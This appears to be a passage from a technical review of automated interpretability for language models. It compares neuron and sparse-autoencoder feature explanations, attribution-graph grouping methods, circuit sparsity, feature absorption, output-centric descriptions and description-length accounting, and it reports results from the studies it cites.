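In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach in which a language model groups units by reading their descriptions. The units were transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini wrote a short label for each feature from five strongly activating excerpts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It also received the prompt under study, but only to settle ambiguities.

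GPT-5 mini then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes and assigns the others in batches. In a final pass, it merges, renames or drops supernodes, and it can leave any feature ungrouped. A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and one with around 585 costs about 60 cents.

To see whether the groups were readable, Patel and colleagues compared them with human-made groups for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for human-made groups and 81% for automatic ones of similar size. This test favours the automatic method, which formed its groups from those same descriptions. In a second test, the model had to recognise texts that activate a group's features, and it scored 82% for both kinds of group.

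The best evidence comes from 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the graph contained a suitable feature but GPT-5 mini failed to group it, and in the last, the graph had no such feature. Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, so they affected the model's answer and were not just plausible names.

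Short labels are therefore good enough to find a step in a circuit when that step is a familiar concept such as Texas, which supports using them as an index.

Labels were much less useful for addition. On about 200 problems, the method produced 1,885 supernodes, and only 12 had names that described a step in the calculation. Most names referred to a digit, a symbol, or numbers in general. On a sample of the addition graphs, the supernodes still passed the first readability test 87% of the time, so supernodes can be easy to recognise without showing how the model adds.

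The method also did worse with plain neurons, grouping only 22% of them in the graphs about capitals, compared with 60% of transcoder features. This led Patel and colleagues to suggest that many neurons have no clear concept. ADAG places every neuron in a cluster because it doesn't need a sensible label for each one first. Nobody has compared the two methods' groups on the same neurons.

Writing explanations automatically is cheap enough that researchers can use it to search for unexpected behaviour. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 incomplete passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. The researchers read the ten most promising and judged two worth reporting.

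In one graph, the model continued the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model had planned ahead, but they didn't test this by changing those features. They also didn't read the other 990 graphs, so they don't know how many interesting ones the search missed.

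### Probe prompting

Birardi groups features by testing them on new prompts. A language model lists the concepts likely to matter in a graph and writes four or five probe prompts about them. For the question about Munich, these might include "A major city in Germany is Munich" and "The capital city of Germany is Berlin". The software records where each feature fires most strongly in each probe, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

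The software classifies a feature as a word detector if it nearly always peaks on the same word, as a concept if it peaks on several related words, and as a relationship if it fires across much of a sentence. If a feature in a later layer peaks on words such as "is", just before an answer, the software treats it as promoting that answer. The software groups features with the same role and name into a supernode.

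Fixed rules let a researcher see why a feature ended up in a group. But Birardi set the thresholds by hand, and English rules failed on a French prompt until someone added French function words.

The first version, from November 2025, covered five prompts and had no interventions. Features grouped by the rules peaked on the same token more consistently than features grouped by geometric similarity (0.43 compared with 0.18), but this is weak evidence because the rules sort features by where they peak. The simplified graphs also lost some of the original explanation, as the share of influence on the answer that ran through the features they kept fell from 0.70 to 0.54.

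A 2026 revision, written with Gonçalo Paulo, added 44,596 intervention runs. The researchers suppressed the groups for one entity and amplified those for another, to see whether the answer changed to match. For example, when they asked the model about a city in Indiana and swapped in features for Minnesota, it answered "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". The table shows how often the new answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation.

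| Subject | All labelled groups | Best combination of groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states and capitals | 31.5% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Books and authors | 5.6% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Products and founders | 23.5% | 34.1% | 1.5% |
| Paintings and painters | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled ones. The labels therefore identify features that can redirect an answer, at least outside the paintings. The researchers chose the best of seven combinations after testing them all, so the results in the third column are somewhat inflated. In the first three subjects, however, the best combination always left out the features for the entity in the question and kept those for the intermediate step and the answer.

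For the Dallas graph, the researchers could also compare the automatic groups with a person's. They started from questions about the 49 other states and tried to change each answer to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones, and none when they shuffled the names of the human groups. The human groups needed far fewer features, an average of four per attempt compared with 96.5, so the automatic groups probably contain many unnecessary features.

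All of these tests use two-step factual questions in English and one small model, Gemma 2 2B. It is unknown whether the rules would work for code, dialogue or longer reasoning.

### How much the interventions support

The three projects used interventions for some results and only scores for others.

| Method | Tested by intervention | Tested only by scores |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Clusters for capitals, pills and addition | Quality of descriptions compared with an expert's |
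| Patel and colleagues | Intermediate steps in questions about capitals | 15 graphs compared with human groups, and addition |
| Birardi | Swaps in four subjects, in the 2026 revision | The five original prompts |

Some interventions are also stronger evidence for a label than others. In three of Birardi's four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they hardly ever produced the intended new answer. Making an answer less likely is therefore weak evidence that a group of features has the right name. Neither Arora and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues report interventions on random groups of the same size. Their most convincing interventions make a particular answer more likely, as doubling the supernode for the right state does.

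### One graph, three sets of groups

The six invented neurons show how the choice of evidence affects the groups. In the last column, we assume that A and F respond to several German words but most strongly to "Germany", and that B responds most strongly to "Munich" because none of the probes mentions beer.

| Neuron | Short label | ADAG | Patel and colleagues | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
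| A | Germany | Munich to German answers | Germany | Germany |
| B | beer | Munich to German answers | left out | Munich |
| C | Munich | Munich to German answers | Munich | Munich |
| D | say a capital city | capital to Berlin | say a capital city | say Berlin |
| E | money and investment | capital to Berlin | left out | capital |
| F | Germany | suppresses German answers | Germany | Germany |

The other two methods group A with F, although A promotes "Berlin" and F suppresses it. Their contributions are 4 and −4, so zeroing the "Germany" group would have no direct effect on "Berlin", and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the country plays no part in the answer. GPT-5 mini would separate the two features if the tokens that F suppresses led it to label F differently, but probe prompting doesn't use a feature's effects on the output to form groups.

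ADAG keeps A and F apart but puts "Munich" and "Germany" in one cluster, because both neurons trace back to the same word and promote the same answers. This hides the step from city to country. Its real "Dallas Texas" cluster may have the same fault, since a manual grouping of Llama's neurons separates Dallas from Texas. Short labels preserve the distinction between a city and the place that contains it. Arora and colleagues note that their clustering method can use other kinds of evidence, so a future version could add labels or raw activations to the profiles.

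## Is the neuron or the sentence at fault?

Patel and colleagues suspect that many neurons don't correspond to a clear concept. If so, one-sentence explanations fail because they describe the wrong units, and the same format might work for learned features. If neurons are good units but respond to too much for one sentence to describe, the format has to change instead. Neurons and learned features could also both be poor units, and then changing only the unit or only the format would not be enough.

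### The case for learned features

Training pushes an SAE towards units that are easy to describe. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual objective. With *x* for the activation vector, *x̂* for the SAE's reconstruction of it and *z<sub>i</sub>* for the activation of feature *i*, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty that discourages many features from being active at once, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The resulting features often correspond to particular tokens, grammatical structures or patterns of meaning.

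*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that each unit can have its own concept only if there are at least as many units as concepts. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Nobody knows how many concepts a layer represents, but if it were 50,000, some neurons would have to serve several. An SAE can have as many features as its designers choose.

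Tests of descriptions mostly favour features, as Paulo and colleagues found in language models and Bağcı and colleagues found in DINOv2. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o rated the interpretability of 100 features from each of several SAEs, and the best design averaged more than 4.4 out of 5. These ratings are weaker evidence than those tests, because most of them matched a person's only to within 2 points.

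*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests sparsity without an SAE by training a language model in which only the most active neurons keep their activations. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and used each description to predict which of 20 new excerpts activated the neuron, as half of them did. It was right 86.6% of the time, 43% more often than for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well (about 61%). Guessing would give 50%. Sparser neurons seem easier to describe, but this method can't help with models that are already trained.

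### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call splitting. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for months, and a larger one might have twelve, one for each month. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models the simplest case, in which the narrow features keep the broad feature's direction and divide its activations among them. Each of the twelve could still have an accurate short label. But neither SAE is obviously the right one, so splitting casts doubt on the idea that an SAE finds the model's own units.

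Absorption is a bigger problem for labels. A general feature stops firing on some of the inputs its label covers because a more specific feature fires on them instead. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fires on most such words but fails to fire on others for no apparent reason.

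The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why training encourages this. Let *w*<sub>1</sub> be the direction for "starts with S" and *w*<sub>2</sub> the direction for "snake", at right angles to each other and both of length 1. The activation vector is *w*<sub>1</sub> for other words that start with S and *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> for "snake". An SAE can move a share δ of the general direction into the snake feature, whose direction becomes *w*<sub>2</sub> + δ*w*<sub>1</sub>. On "snake", the general feature then needs an activation of only 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is still exact:

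$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2+\delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

If *p* is the share of tokens that are "snake" and *g* the share that are other words starting with S, the average sum of activations is

$$g + p\,(2-\delta)$$

The SAE's penalty falls as δ grows. With *g* = 0.09 and an unrealistically high *p* of 0.01, it falls from 0.11 to 0.10 by the time δ reaches 1. At that point the general feature no longer fires on "snake", so its label is wrong.

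To measure absorption, researchers train a simple classifier to recognise a word's first letter from the activation vector. They then look for words that the classifier gets right but the main features for that letter miss, and where another feature with a direction similar to the classifier's fires instead. The survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. The classifier's direction is only a stand-in for whatever the model uses.

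If a feature missed 35% of the words its label covers, the label would have a precision of 65% and, by the earlier arithmetic, a simulation score of about 0.81. A label can therefore score well despite absorption. An accurate label would have to list the exceptions, so a longer explanation would still be needed.

Researchers are trying to repair these faults. *C²R* (2026), for instance, adds a penalty for spreading one feature's activity over several units.

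### Reconstruction error and weak activations

An SAE also fails to capture part of the model's activations. This made DINOv2 less accurate when it ran on an SAE's reconstructions, and no set of feature labels can explain the missing part. Allowing more features to fire reduces the error but can make them harder to describe. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that two common types of SAE tended to be less interpretable with 128 active features than with 32. A version trained at many levels of sparsity at once had almost the same interpretability score at both, so better training can avoid much of this trade-off.

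Many features also share the neurons' problem with weak activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted features into five groups by how accurately a reader could predict them. Accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations to the weakest only in the best group, and dropped sharply in the other four.

### A fairer test for neurons

Most researchers who trace circuits use learned features because they expect circuits of neurons to be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their results are the basis for ADAG.

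They used a standard test of subject-verb agreement, in which a model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to test it. Each circuit consisted of the units that contributed most to the preference for the right verb. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness and completeness. Completeness here means how little of the preference remains without the circuit.

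One change from earlier comparisons was where they measured the neurons. Earlier studies had used the numbers that an MLP sends to the rest of the model. Before that point, a step called the down projection mixes all the neurons together. Suppose an MLP has three neurons with activations *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>, and two outputs:

$$o_1 = h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3, \qquad o_2 = -h_1 + h_2 + h_3$$

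If only *h*<sub>1</sub> depends on whether the subject is plural, a circuit built from neurons needs just that neuron, while a circuit built from outputs needs both outputs. In a real model, one neuron can affect thousands of outputs. Measuring neurons before the down projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller and removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

The other change was a new way of estimating each neuron's contribution. The older method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the singular sentence to its value on the plural one. At each step it measures the effect on the verb preference *m*. The researchers used ten steps, each of which requires a separate pass backwards through the model. Their method, RelP, needs only one. With *v* for the activation on the original sentence and *v′* for the activation on the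 sentence with the other number, the contribution is

$$(v-v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

RelP calculates the derivative in a simplified copy of the model, with attention patterns and other nonlinear parts frozen at their values for that sentence. Each Llama neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, so tracing its activation back through both counts it twice. If the numbers are 3 and 4 and their product is multiplied by a frozen factor of 0.5, the activation is 6, but tracing it back attributes 6 to each number, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the result. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose neurons and tested the circuits in the original model.

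With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. The circuits were as small as those made of SAE features. Neurons also did about as well as SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, where enlarging the SAE made little difference.

This removes one reason for preferring SAE features, and neurons also have no reconstruction error. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour.

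### Dallas and Austin again, in neurons

The team then repeated Anthropic's experiment on state capitals, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and no transcoder. For the question about Dallas, their software found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL.

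The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions and left out the other 234, which makes the match with Anthropic's groups less impressive. Still, the interventions show that some neurons have a clear role in this task.

The automatic labels often don't describe that role. The labels below come from Transluce's database of Llama's neurons.

| Neuron | Role in the task | Label |
|---|---|---|
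| Layer 30, neuron 8371 | promotes "Austin" | words ending in "un" |
| Layer 21, neuron 10677 | sums that end in 1 | the word "and" before lists |
| Layer 28, neuron 10436 | sums that end in 7 | years ending in 7, in texts on US presidents or history |
| Layer 24, neuron 8034 | sums with 6 as the tens digit | history, especially Lyndon B. Johnson |
| Layer 19, neuron 12056 | plural subjects in English | direct references to objects or concepts |

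The roles in addition seem to be real. For every digit from 0 to 9, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from other sums, with an AUC above 0.9. When they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which shouldn't matter in decimal addition, the AUCs stayed close to chance.

Some of the labels may be badly chosen. "Numbers ending in 7" is short and would cover both the years and the sums, and a label about the 1960s hints at the tens digit. But other neurons in the circuits seem to have several meanings. One fires positively at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in languages such as German and Ukrainian. Even Transluce's separate labels for positive and negative activations don't always distinguish such meanings cleanly.

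### Eighteen neurons in Pythia 1B

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a still smaller circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training. At that point, controlling at least half of the behaviour took about 555 neurons at the subject. By the end of training, about 31 were enough, although the model was no better at the task.

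The researchers built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head from the final model. Ten neurons fire on plural subjects, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from the version of the sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to that version's value.

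The circuit also worked on new nouns and verbs and on sentences from Wikipedia. But it largely failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The second figure fell to 42% on these sentences. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim to have found the complete mechanism.

The ten neurons at the subject are good candidates for a short label. On inputs such as "The guards", one of them had an average activation of 3.3 for plural nouns and −0.1 for both singular nouns and other kinds of words. But the researchers tested this preference for plurals only on single words after "The", so the neurons might also respond to something else in longer texts.

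A label like "plural subject" would be misleading for some of the neurons near the verb. Four of them fire when the subject is plural but make the plural verb less likely, and a fifth makes singular verbs less likely. Together, the five weaken agreement. Replacing their activations with their averages raised the preference for the right verb by about 25%.

Neurons may not be the best units everywhere in this model. Yao and colleagues found that a single direction in the attention head's 256-number output carried almost all of the head's effect on agreement. They had to learn that direction from examples.

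### What a small circuit implies

A small circuit shows that a model concentrates the information for one task in a few units, but not that those units have only one meaning. Suppose a neuron fires on plural subjects (0.2% of all tokens) and on an unrelated trigger (another 0.8%). If the sentences in a subject-verb agreement task never contain the other trigger, "plural subjects" predicts the neuron's firing perfectly on that task. But on ordinary text, the label has a recall of 20% and a simulation score of about 0.45. The circuit would be just as small and faithful if the other trigger didn't exist.

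The agreement test also makes small circuits more likely. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the score measures only the choice between two verb forms, so a circuit doesn't have to explain how the model knows that a verb comes next. Predicting ordinary text may require many more neurons.

Sparsity isn't a reliable sign of interpretability even among learned features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined several SAEs, which increased the total number of active features, and concluded that this total was a poor guide to the features' interpretability.

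The results for Llama and Pythia therefore support explaining what a neuron does in a particular task, as ADAG does, more than they support labels meant to hold for all text. They also weaken the argument that neurons are useless as units, since SAE features did not produce smaller circuits and have faults of their own.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and SAE features by the size of their circuits, but circuit size doesn't show which are easier to explain. A direct test would vary the unit and the format of the explanation separately. In one layer of one model, the same explainer would describe every neuron and every SAE feature twice, once in a single sentence and once in a longer text with separate meanings and conditions.

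A simulator would then predict all the activations from each set of explanations. Researchers would replace the model's real activations with these predictions and compute the ablation score from the 2023 work, on ordinary text and on several tasks. Replacing all the units at once would expose false predictions that separate tests can miss, and would penalize the SAE for its reconstruction error. The neuron explanations and the feature explanations should also have the same total word count, since a larger dictionary would otherwise come with more text.

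The invented scores below show how the results could separate the three views.

| | Neurons, one sentence | Neurons, longer text | Features, one sentence | Features, longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron is at fault | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The sentence is at fault | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both units are poor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A smaller version could start with the 200 or so neurons in Llama's agreement circuits. Researchers would write one set of labels from ordinary text and another from agreement sentences, then use each set to simulate the neurons on both kinds of text. If simulations based on the ordinary-text labels preserved the model's choice of verb and also predicted the neurons' activations elsewhere, short labels would be adequate for these neurons. If each set worked only on the kind of text it came from, the explanations would have to state which kind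 of text they apply to.

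## What an explanation must predict, and what added detail costs

How explanations compare depends on what they are supposed to predict. Most researchers test whether an explanation predicts when a unit fires. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists only three studies that test descriptions by intervening on the model. But someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know how a unit affects the output. Longer explanations also raise the question of whether the extra detail helps anyone understand the unit or only fits the examples more closely.

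### Describing what a unit changes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description should cover both what activates a unit and how it affects the output. Their example is a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance and makes words about war more likely. A reader would need both facts to guess that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

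They describe a unit's effects in two ways. VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, as ROTATE does with a neuron's weights. Suppose the direction is (1, 2), and the matrix holds (1, 3) for "war" and (2, −1) for "rain". The scores are 1 + 6 = 7 for "war" and 2 − 2 = 0 for "rain", so the unit promotes "war". TokenChange holds the unit at a high activation while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the resulting tokens into a description.

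The researchers compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, based on strongly activating excerpts, for about 12,000 SAE features and neurons. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five.

In the output test, the researchers hold the unit at a high activation while the model continues openings such as "I think". They do the same with two other randomly chosen units. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of continuations fits it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

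Ordinary descriptions usually did better on the input test, and descriptions of effects did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining them worked best, and for Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The exception was Transluce's labels for Llama's neurons, which stayed ahead on the input test. Transluce had chosen those labels by how well they predicted activations.

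Even the best scores on the output test were modest, at about 66% for features of the vectors that pass between layers and 45% to 50% for units in the MLPs. If the judge recognises the right texts in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, its success rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. By this formula, the judge recognised the right texts in about half of cases at 66%, and in about a fifth to a quarter at 45% to 50%. The test also keeps the unit highly active at every token, which would be unusual in ordinary text. A description can therefore pass without capturing the unit's normal contribution, which OpenAI's ablation score measures.

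Descriptions of effects also have gaps. VocabProj does worse in early layers, presumably because units there act mainly through later layers. Neither method can describe an effect that the model's vocabulary doesn't naturally express, such as one that depends on a token's position.

Describing a unit's effects has the advantage of not requiring a text on which the unit fires. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features never fired on the text researchers had tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions of effects to write 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features. Among the features between layers, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9% of those in MLPs. With so many prompts per feature, some features may have fired by chance.

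One label is often enough for both purposes. Among 100 SAE features whose descriptions passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar for 41. For another 23, the description of the effect was a more general version of the other. For 23 more, the descriptions covered different aspects and together gave a fuller account. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. All 100 features were probably easier to describe than average, since both of their descriptions had already passed.

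These results are a good reason to record both when a unit fires and what it changes, though this usually makes the description longer. Length may also affect how a description scores on the tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer description makes it easier to write a sentence with at least one activating token, and that a concise one is easier to match to generated text.

### Counting detail in bits

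One way to decide whether a detail is worth its length is to count bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general form, in which the best hypothesis *H* for some data *D* minimises

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to specify the data once the hypothesis is known. For neurons, *H* is the explanation and *D* is the activations. An added detail is worthwhile if it removes more bits from the second term than it adds to the first. A detail that only describes a coincidence in the activations usually doesn't remove enough bits to meet this test.

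Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activation vectors to a friend who has the SAE's dictionary. For each token, the sender states which features are active and how strongly. If *L*<sub>0</sub> features are active out of *D*, and each activation takes *B* bits, the message needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

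bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000, at 7 bits each, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, which loses 7% of the variance.

The friend also needs the dictionary, which has 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. Saving 3,971 bits per token offsets this after about 39,000 tokens. A large explanation can therefore save bits overall if it applies to enough text.

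Making an SAE sparser doesn't always shorten the description. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a description length of 13,993 bits per token for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006 bits. This is still more than the 1,405 bits for the real SAE, so their conclusion holds.

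They also trained SAEs of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The shortest description came from an SAE whose features looked like pen strokes. The features looked like whole digits in sparser SAEs and small fragments in denser ones.

The same accounting can show when a combination of two concepts should have its own entry. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. Describing where each occurs takes 0.94 bits per token in total. Splitting them into "A alone", "B alone" and "both" takes 0.95 bits, so the extra entry makes the description slightly longer. But if A and B occur together on 8% of tokens, the three entries take only 0.69 bits. A sparsity penalty would favour the three entries in both cases.

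Conditions can save bits too. If half of all inputs are about animals and half of those are about birds, separate yes-or-no entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per input on average. Stating whether the input is about an animal and, only if it is, whether that animal is a bird takes 1.5 bits.

But a short code can be unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can understand each feature separately, so that the explanation of several features is roughly the sum of their individual explanations. This allows conditions like "bird" under "animal" but rules out explanations in which any feature may depend on any other.

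*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises the further question of what the short description should describe. Its method divides a model's parameters, instead of its activations, into simple parts and aims to need only a few of them for any one input. The method has been applied to a small four-layer language model.

### One neuron on 100,000 tokens

The same arithmetic applies to a sentence about a neuron. Suppose we test the two-trigger neuron from the earlier correlation example on 100,000 tokens. Its activation is again either 0 or 1, and it fires on the 2,000 tokens that fit trigger A and the 1,000 that fit trigger B.

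If a neuron fires on *k* of *n* tokens, and the explanation gives no hint which ones, specifying them takes about *n* × *H*(*k*/*n*) bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With no explanation, this is 100,000 × *H*(0.03), or about 19,440 bits. A sentence that names A accounts for 2,000 tokens exactly. That leaves 1,000 firings among the other 98,000 tokens:

$$98{,}000 \times H(1/98) \approx 8{,}050 \text{ bits}$$

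The explanation itself also costs something. We assume 180 bits for each clause, which is 12 tokens at 15 bits each.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left for the activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19,440 | 19,440 |
| Names A | 180 | 8,050 | 8,230 |
| Names A and B | 360 | 0 | 360 |

The clause about B takes 180 bits to state and saves 8,050. The exact number of bits it takes hardly matters, because the clause would be worthwhile even if it took 40 times as many.

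Now suppose the neuron also fires on three stray tokens that fit neither trigger. Listing their positions among the remaining 97,000 tokens takes

$$\log_2 \binom{97{,}000}{3} \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

A third clause would use 180 bits to save 47, so it is better to leave these tokens unexplained. The clause would start to save more bits than it uses at about 13 such firings.

This verdict depends on the amount of text. At the same rate, a million tokens would contain about 30 firings, and listing them would take about 489 bits. A clause that covered all 30 would then be worth adding, but if the original three were accidents, a clause written to fit them wouldn't cover the other 27. More text therefore helps to separate a rare but real trigger from noise.

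Oikarinen and Weng instead use a fixed threshold on the score, a minimum gain of 0.02 in correlation. This rule would accept B in this example, but it would reject the rare trigger however much text there was, because the trigger's share of the firings stays tiny.

The two criteria can also rank explanations differently. In the earlier example of NeuronScope's scoring, five imprecise descriptions together had a lower correlation (0.60) than the description of A alone (0.66). By description length, the list of five ranks first. On 100,000 tokens, it takes 900 bits and leaves about 6,360, for a total of about 7,260, while the description of A takes 180 and leaves about 10,790, or about 10,970 in total. The ranking changes because description length accounts for how often a match is right, whereas the correlation was calculated as if every match were a firm prediction. To benefit from this,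 a reader would need to know how reliable each entry is, which would add a few more bits.

The main weakness of this approach is that it values a detail by how many firings it explains, so a trigger that occurs three times gets little weight even if those are the three times the model helps someone build a weapon. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the error to be measured by how much worse the model's predictions become, which would account for what a unit changes as well as when it fires. A safety researcher would still have to give extra weight to rare triggers that matter.

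The number of words needed to describe a concept also depends on what the reader already knows. English has a single word for dogs, but a neuron might respond to a single concept that would take a paragraph to define. An explainer that penalized each word would tend to leave that concept out.

### Functions with known answers

A longer explanation can save more bits than it adds on one set of texts and still describe the neuron wrongly. Researchers can check an explanation method on cases where they know the right answer. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 functions for this purpose, which work on numbers, strings of letters or the meanings of words.

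Some of the functions on words closely match the formats discussed here. Sixty respond to either of two unrelated subjects, such as winter sports or plants, so a full description of them needs a list. Others have an exception, so their description needs a condition. For example, one function gives a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. A language model implements these functions by following a written rule, and the explainer can only try inputs and observe the results.

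The researchers tested three ways to gather evidence. In the first, the explainer saw a fixed set of examples, two related to the function's subject and eight unrelated. In the second, it acted as an agent and chose its own inputs. In the third, it started from the examples and then ran its own tests. A judge then read the description and picked which of three cases fit it, so guessing would score about 0.33. These are the results for GPT-4, a 2023 model.

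| Evidence | Functions that respond to subjects | Functions that relate words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agent's own tests | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The agent did badly on subjects when it started without examples, because it tried common words like "apple" and "dog" and missed specialised subjects such as spiders. For relations, running experiments helped a lot beyond the examples alone. This supports letting an explainer test its own conditions, as Neuron to Graph does by editing text.

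A vague description can also pass these tests easily. On string functions, the judge gave GPT-4's descriptions a score of 0.82, but only 23% of its programs for the same functions reproduced the output exactly. For functions with an exception, only two of the ten test questions came from the exception, so a description that omitted it could still yield correct answers to the other eight.

A method that writes lists should produce one entry for a FIND function with one subject and two for a function with two. PRISM always writes five labels, so it would fail this check unless someone merged its duplicates. A method that passes this check on FIND could still fail on real neurons, which may have no good short description. Every FIND function that responds to a subject must have one, because it started as a rule in English.

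### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control applies the same method to a network with random parameters. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so an explanation that scores as well there as in a trained model is poor evidence of learned computation.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including the models before any training. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

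The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in smaller models. The team also gave the trained model random noise in place of its usual representation of each token, so that the same word looked different every time. Labels then scored close to chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern.

The labels for random networks may well be true. A random network still represents the word "cat" in much the same way wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on it. "The word 'cat'" is an accurate label for that feature, but it describes a pattern that was already in the text.

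Another measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where researchers expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the random ones. The team claims only that average scores for labels don't show the difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

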